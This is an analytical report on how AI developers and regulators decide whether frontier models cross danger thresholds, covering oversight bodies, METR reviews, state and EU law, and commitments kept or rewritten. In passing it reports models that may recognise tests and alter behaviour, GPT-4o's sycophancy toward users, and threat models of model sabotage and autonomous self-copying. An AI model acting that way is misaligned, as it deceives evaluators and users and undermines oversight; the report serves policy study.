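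Anthropic has changed this process several times since February. It at first required comments from "separate internal reviewers", but now asks only for comprehensive internal feedback. In February, all staff with ordinary clearance were to receive unredacted reports. Since July, most of them have received a lightly redacted version, a change the company attributes to its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

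Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about who they would be. The trust also receives regular briefings. It had not yet asked for a review when TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appeared. These powers help the trust learn about a dangerous decision but don't let it block one. It can't block a weaker policy either, because the board only has to consult it before approving changes. Its strongest power is its say over who sits on the board, which works slowly.

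Although Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, the policy still obliges it to delay development and release in two situations. Both concern models that pass its threshold for AI-accelerated research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
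- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. No outside body can declare that one does.

Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. At least one director must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

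### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a threshold, but it can only make recommendations. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision, and can do so without waiting for the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

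The committee gained firmer authority in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied with the change. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's trust lacks this power, and OpenAI's executives can't simply withdraw it from the committee, because state officials negotiated it. The announced terms mention halting releases but not halting training.

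A committee can use such a power only if it learns of a danger in time. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts are compatible on where the work is done, but neither makes clear whether a specialist's warning would reach the committee if Jain or the chief executive disagreed with it.

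Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three internal councils that might review the response to a warning: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that had reached a critical level could go on general release only after the "appropriate" body found the safety argument adequate. The framework did not make clear which council would decide a particular case or what would happen if two disagreed. Because Google DeepMind is part of Google, it has no separate board between these councils and Google's management.

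### The GPT-4 test in India

An approval process can fail because someone skips it. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor and partner, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases beforehand. In late 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that he had heard the test used GPT-4 and went ahead without the board's approval. He added that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after reports that Bing was behaving strangely.

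Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but then told the newspaper that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also said that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft thus confirmed the central point of Kokotajlo's second-hand account.

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, described in 2025 how OpenAI's directors learned of the missed approval. An employee told one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey presents this as one of several episodes that made the directors lose trust in Altman. The board used its legal power to dismiss him in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

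The test was apparently small, and there is no public evidence that it injured anyone. But the joint board had no practical control over the model, because Microsoft already had a working copy and could run it without the board's help.

### What METR could see

AI companies began giving outsiders much more access in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and some non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so outside review may at least lead a company to improve its argument.

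*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines a different part of the August report, where Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their text but did neither.

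Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their agreement that the risk was low is a weak basis for trusting the next model, because capability limits disappear as models improve.

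METR's access has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions, though it can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

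METR soon used that right. On November 5 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let the evaluators state their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

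Deeper access can thus leave readers less able to check a review. Anthropic removed nothing from what the October reviewers wrote. The November team saw far more, but the public has to take much of its judgment on trust. That judgment was only partly favorable to the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but judged that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

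Outside review also tends to come too late to stop anything. The November review judged models as they stood on July 15, almost four months earlier. Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review if a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and omits information readers need to assess the risk. But reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and the company asks for their comments within another 30 days. The comments may therefore arrive up to 37 days after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally have made their decision. Anthropic hopes reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust consider a report.

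Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Anthropic's rules bar reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone there. The rules don't exclude friends or former partners, though Gyges notes that an accountant who had once lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

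Gyges is right that METR can only advise. A trial's monitoring committee is also only advisory, but in a blinded trial it knows results that the sponsor doesn't. Anthropic already has the evidence it gives METR and can act before METR has formed an opinion. METR can still make a poor decision more embarrassing, but that influences the company only if it cares about its reputation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

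Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

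Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both sides could be partly right, since a company may have a legitimate confidentiality rule and still enforce it in a way that frightens other staff. Whatever OpenAI intended, evaluators learn less if employees now hesitate to answer their questions.

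California law would give employees in this position limited help. It protects staff who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to a private evaluator such as METR.

### Who can compel a stop by law

Four sets of rules or promises apply, or will soon apply, to the largest AI developers. Only the European set includes a power to keep a model from customers.

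| Law or agreement | Can it halt training? | Can it block a release? | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No | No | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act | Not directly | Yes, within the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks |

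President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Anthropic cited the Accord when it announced METR's access. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own threshold, but the pledge doesn't penalize the company for continuing.

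California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised in its framework to pause at a threshold and then broke that promise, the state could seek a fine but could not order the pause. The company could also change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

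Developers have limited this exposure by separating their legal documents from their safety policies. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework, as GovAI notes, and OpenAI has a similar document. A developer that breaches its better-known safety policy therefore does not necessarily break the law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic's legal framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models in use inside the company. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value while testing methods are changing quickly, but it also makes the promises most relevant to a pause the hardest for a state to enforce.

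The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Under the amended law, companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

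The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is the nearest equivalent to the FDA's clinical hold, but it applies to the European market rather than to training. The EU AI Act also exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale, and lawyers disagree about how much the exemption covers. A developer could obey a Commission order to withdraw its model from the European market and still train it and use it internally in the United States.

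## What happens when AI test results fall near a threshold?

When test results fall near a threshold, a developer often can't show whether its model has crossed it. In February 2026, after more than two years of working with preset capability levels, Anthropic said it had found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Clinical trial committees also face ambiguous data, but they know which outcomes they are counting.

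### Why a capability is harder to read than a death

A trial committee can count deaths, the harm it wants to prevent, but an AI developer has to infer the danger from a model's scores on easier stand-in tasks.

The biology results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, show how loosely a test score can track danger. One test covered the steps of acquiring a virus. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50 percent would rule out the ASL-3 level of danger, a score above 80 percent would point to it, and a score in between would call for more testing. Counting the best of five attempts, Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent on an influenza task and 90 percent on a coronavirus task. Two older models had scored 84.5 and 89 percent on the influenza task. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's strongest model in biology, so scoring one point below the 80 percent threshold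 on influenza hardly meant it was safer than the older models that had passed it.

Experiments with people come closer to the real danger, but they are small. Anthropic asked 20 biologists with doctorates to spend up to 20 hours writing plans for new biological procedures, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic concluded that this fell short of its threshold, because it had decided beforehand that some participants would have to succeed fully, and the expert graders did not broadly agree that any one plan was likely to succeed.

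Testers can also fail to bring out what a model can do. Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 190 times faster with Anthropic's usual scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. With an experimental scaffold, it made the code run 427 times faster. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, a single try will usually suggest that it can't do the task. Ten independent tries will produce at least one success about 65 percent of the time:

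1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

An AI model may recognize a test and change its behavior, whereas a drug doesn't act differently because someone is measuring it. Anthropic has tried suppressing the internal signals that accompany this recognition and then testing the model again. One limitation Anthropic still listed in its August 2026 risk report was that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

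AI test results also go out of date, whereas waiting in a clinical trial brings more data about the same drug. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk, but the results stayed ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high.

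### Adding safeguards without proof

Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards but said it had not determined whether the model needed them. It had ruled out that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, needed them. Anthropic explained in an accompanying report that it could not do the same for Opus 4 because the new model did clearly better on the most important tests. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

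The safeguards for Opus 4 were substantial but narrow. Anthropic added programs that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, these limits would make copying them take a long time. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

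Anthropic never got a clear answer. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that more than nine months after the activation, and despite a well-funded randomized trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

This is the best example of a developer acting on uncertain evidence, though Anthropic could keep selling the model and later called the costs reasonable. Eight days before the release, it had also narrowed the range of insiders its security measures were required to stop.

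OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer by itself, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to its GPT-5 reasoning model in August, and to the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. In August 2026 it extended the approach to a Critical threshold with Astra, and paused some of its own work before it was sure that the model had crossed that threshold.

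Precaution protects the public from the developer's own model but does little to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to show governments and other companies. Instead, it could say only that it was unable to rule out the danger, which it concedes is a weak argument for industry-wide action.

### Ruling out a threshold by judgment

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, a threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross it if it could take over the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company remotely. Anthropic had set a line for each of its automated tests:

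| Task | Line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times; 427 with the experimental scaffold |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Forecast a data series, hard version (lower is better) | Error of 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90 percent of test cases | 98 percent of basic cases, 66 percent of complex ones |
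| Fix difficult software bugs (a test for a lower threshold) | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 on average |

The model passed most of the tests for AI R&D-4 but narrowly failed the one for an easier threshold, so the cutoffs didn't form a consistent scale. Anthropic treated them as reference points that could not decide the matter automatically. It concluded that most of the tests were now too easy to rule anything out and that it would probably stop using them.

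Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether, with three months of improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do so. Anthropic then contacted these last five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

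METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several faults in this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so the result would have looked unanimously reassuring even if every respondent had put the chance at 49 percent. Staff could see from the title that the survey was about ASL-4, and the main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 of 16.

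The follow-up is the most troubling part, even though METR rated it a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure. Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more danger. A drug trial panel that re-examined only the deaths in the treatment arm could likewise unintentionally make the drug look safer. Nobody checked whether any of the eleven reassuring answers also rested on a misunderstanding.

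METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. In Anthropic's survey, staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity by between 30 and 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this kind of automation was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6, during which there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it made its decision. If METR had considered only the evidence in the original risk report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

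In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought the model was safe to release but said the system for deciding this had "broken down". He added that every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic acknowledged much of this, calling the result a "gray zone" and its assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. Although Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold, it took most of the precautions for a model above it. To avoid depending on that judgment, the company wrote the report on sabotage risks that a crossing would have required. The other requirement was ASL-3 security, which the model already had.

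### Changing the measurement

A developer can also respond to an unclear result by changing how it measures. Under one ASL-3 threshold in Anthropic's first policy, a model would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own if it succeeded on half of a listed set of tasks. Anthropic later replaced those tasks, which it described as placeholders, with new autonomy tasks. Then, in October 2024, it replaced such prespecified tests with an overall case, in which staff weigh all the evidence and argue that a model is far enough from the threshold.

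There was a good reason for the change, because a fixed list of tasks soon becomes too easy or turns out to measure the wrong thing. But outsiders now have to judge whether Anthropic's argument is convincing, whereas under the first policy anyone with the results could have told whether a model had passed half the tasks.

Anthropic has also changed the thresholds for individual tests. In one trial, experts wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic said that an average below 4.5 failures among people using the model would be an important sign of growing capability. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 for Opus 4.6 because it thought this better reflected how hard it is to carry out a protocol in a real laboratory.

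The new threshold is harder for a model to reach, so the change delays any warning. It didn't affect this decision, because the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds. But Anthropic knew when it made the change that people using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, not far above the old threshold. The comparison between models is rough, since the Opus 4.5 group had four days for the task and the Opus 4.6 group had three.

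On February 24, two weeks after calling its AI R&D-4 assessment too subjective, Anthropic dropped that threshold in a new policy. According to GovAI, it kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model that might or might not have crossed the old threshold was now well below the remaining one. Anthropic also stopped promising the detailed safety argument that AI R&D-4 would have required, although its new risk reports may include some of the same material.

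The wording of the remaining threshold was also ambiguous. It could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified the rate of improvement and described the edit as a clarification. The choice mattered because the median productivity gain in the staff survey was 100 percent, so under the productivity reading, half the respondents had in effect reported that the threshold was met.

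### From "not crossed" to "met"

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model announced that spring, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the new threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the extra gains to human research rather than to AI, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card.

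That attribution matters because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. According to Zinner, a company meets it if it makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline pace, AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. A developer that doubles its pace by hiring staff or buying computers has not met it. Someone therefore has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, which can't be observed.

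In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from unpublished figures in the same report. At that pace, a year brings 1.97 years' worth of progress, about 11 days short of the two years the threshold requires. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought the threshold might have been crossed by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

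In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

Anthropic finally disclosed the decision in the prospectus for its share sale. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

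The policy reasonably allows a decision based on expectations, since tests of finished models reveal an acceleration only after the research that caused it. Trial committees also act on forecasts when they stop a trial for futility, but they normally state the calculation and the assumed effect. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had required METR to leave its forecasts out of the public assessment.

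Anthropic's judgments about biological weapons have also become less certain, though it has not found that its models reach the next threshold. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1, a later model, could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon. An outside review by MCNAIR found that this conclusion depended mostly on tests run by people, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgment and expert-level ideas. Such tests are slow and hard to repeat for every new model.

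### Does a costly response discourage a declaration?

GovAI saw an incentive in Anthropic's old policy not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Such an incentive can influence decisions without anyone lying. When the evidence is ambiguous, staff can ask for another test, question worrying results more closely than reassuring ones, or decide that the threshold was set in the wrong place.

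The best direct evidence comes from Karnofsky, who writes that declaring a model past Anthropic's highest research threshold, or past CBRN-4 (substantially helping state weapons programs), could have been "extremely damaging" because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the systems lacked these capabilities, though he says he doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls. Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy, so he had an interest in describing the old rules as harmful, but he had little to gain from admitting that the pressure reached the company's risk assessments.

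Anthropic's decisions only partly fit his account. The company treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold when the safeguards were ready and it could keep selling the model. Declaring that a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold would have added little work, since the company met both requirements anyway. Fear of those requirements therefore doesn't explain why it ruled out a crossing, although declaring one would have brought it closer to the next level, which is far more demanding.

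The incentive was strongest at the CBRN-4 threshold. Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6 while saying the finding was "less clear" than it would like, and it also changed the cutoff in the virus trial for this threshold, as we would expect from the argument about incentives. But the model would have fallen short of either cutoff, and the experts' doubts about the biologists' plans were real evidence that it was below the threshold.

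Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November 2026, nine months after removing the pause commitment. This seems to support Karnofsky's view that people assess risks more honestly when an unwelcome finding doesn't trigger an extreme penalty, but there are other explanations. The models had improved a great deal by then, METR had just published its doubts, and a company selling shares can face legal trouble if it leaves out a known risk. Some investors may also have welcomed the news that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

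So far, developers have been most willing to admit a possible crossing when they could manage the consequences. OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest counterexample, because the company acted on a suspected Critical crossing while responding was still disruptive. Even then, it paused only part of the work and released the model within a month. There are too few cases to tell whether this pattern exists because the expected disruption influences developers' judgment or because they prepare safeguards for the thresholds they expect to reach.

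### Warnings with no threshold attached

Some worrying results don't trigger any rule. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks when it tested Opus 4.6, which scored close to 100 percent on one of the company's main hacking tests. Anthropic responded by investing in harder tests and more monitoring, though its policy required neither.

OpenAI had a similar gap in April 2025, when it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. The company released the update on April 25.

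Users soon found that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its account of the episode, it said that the testers had noticed something important and that launching had been the wrong call.

OpenAI relied on favorable measurements of GPT-4o even though people were uneasy about the model. Opus 4.6 had exceeded the warning thresholds on most of its automated tests, but Anthropic relied on the mostly reassuring judgments of its staff. Each company could defend its choice, and Anthropic's conclusion has held up. But both favored the evidence that let them proceed, and neither had decided in advance which kind of evidence would take priority. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the measurements look good.

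## What did AI developers do when their commitments became costly?

AI developers have mostly kept the commitments that were easy to keep and rewritten the harder ones before having to meet them. They have also held back models when no commitment required it, usually for weeks but sometimes for months. The table lists the main public cases by date.

| Date | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
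| 2022–2023 | Anthropic delays its first Claude model by about six months | Stopped without a trigger |
| Late 2022 | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval | Breached |
| October 2024 | Anthropic reports four small departures from its policy | Breached, then mostly redefined |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the next safety level's tests early | Redefined |
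| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard | Redefined |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | Kept |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic removes its pause commitment | Redefined |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | Stopped without a trigger |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training after security incidents | Stopped without a trigger |
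| August–September 2026 | OpenAI restricts work on Astra, then releases it with safeguards | Kept, by OpenAI's own assessment |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model | Stopped without a trigger |

Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes a lot about its own conduct. It reported that it finished some tests three days late, which outsiders would probably never have learned otherwise. A company that disclosed less could have a cleaner record without having behaved any better.

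The evidence for the earliest case is Amodei's own account. He said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic, which had no safety framework at the time, held back its first model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. The delay may have been expensive, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and Anthropic did not release Claude publicly until the following March.

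### Small breaches and early changes

In October 2024, Anthropic reported four departures from its policy: the late tests, some weak testing methods, a change to the listed autonomy tasks, and tests in one domain that were not designed to establish a safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these had made its models meaningfully more dangerous, and there is no evidence that it was wrong. It promised to track the weak testing methods more carefully, but it dealt with the other three departures by changing the policy. It concluded, among other lessons, that the policy needed more flexibility.

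Some of the changes to these commitments were sensible. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests, so it began testing every six months instead. But if a company relaxes a rule each time it fails to meet it, the company will always appear to be complying.

The same revision weakened a threshold. Under the first policy, a model with an early ability to copy itself and survive on its own would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that required only more testing and faster preparation, because it had come to believe that the ability, at the level first described, was not dangerous enough to justify ASL-3.

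In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise from its original policy, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built a model at the level below. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it activated ASL-3. Under the original promise, it would have had to publicly define the tests for ASL-4 by then.

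Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to keep out sophisticated insiders. It gave a reason for each danger the standard addressed. With chemical and biological weapons, it was mainly worried about many people using an unguarded model. It thought that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, than from theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. With automated AI research, it was worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which could happen without the model being stolen.

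The point about employees is weaker than it looks, because a single thief could publish the weights for everyone. Anthropic may still be right that jailbreaks were the greater danger. The timing is harder to defend, since the company relaxed the standard just before applying it for the first time. Anthropic did not make clear whether it could have met the earlier standard.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

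OpenAI faced a more direct accusation in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken both its own framework and California's SB 53.

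OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that combines High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project rejected this reading and pointed out that OpenAI had admitted having no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

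OpenAI's reading may well be what it originally meant. But the company wrote the ambiguous passage, interpreted it for a model it wanted to release, and judged whether the model fell within that interpretation. Outsiders can dispute the wording, but they lack the evidence to check the judgment about autonomy.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

The most important redefinition came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic removed its pause commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons:

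- Test results near the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade governments or other companies to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

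Anthropic considered keeping the promise but defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily comply. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

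This argument is coherent, but it depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying among the leaders, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, but by its own account, at the time it expected governments to be helping by the time the promise became hard to keep. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like."

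According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards that the company could relax if its rivals were careless, while the new policy starts with weaker ones and adds more if its rivals do too or if Anthropic has a clear lead. For example, the old policy would have required Anthropic to protect a model's weights from state-level thieves in the future, and the new one recommends this protection for the industry. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place.

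Anthropic has replaced its old commitments for higher levels with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades itself. It says these are not hard commitments, although it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. On April 2 it reported that it had achieved two of them by launching research projects on unconventional security measures and finishing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These goals were much easier to meet than a promise to stop training, since the first only required the company to start the projects.

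### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic must still delay a model that crosses its AI-research threshold in either of two cases. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse.

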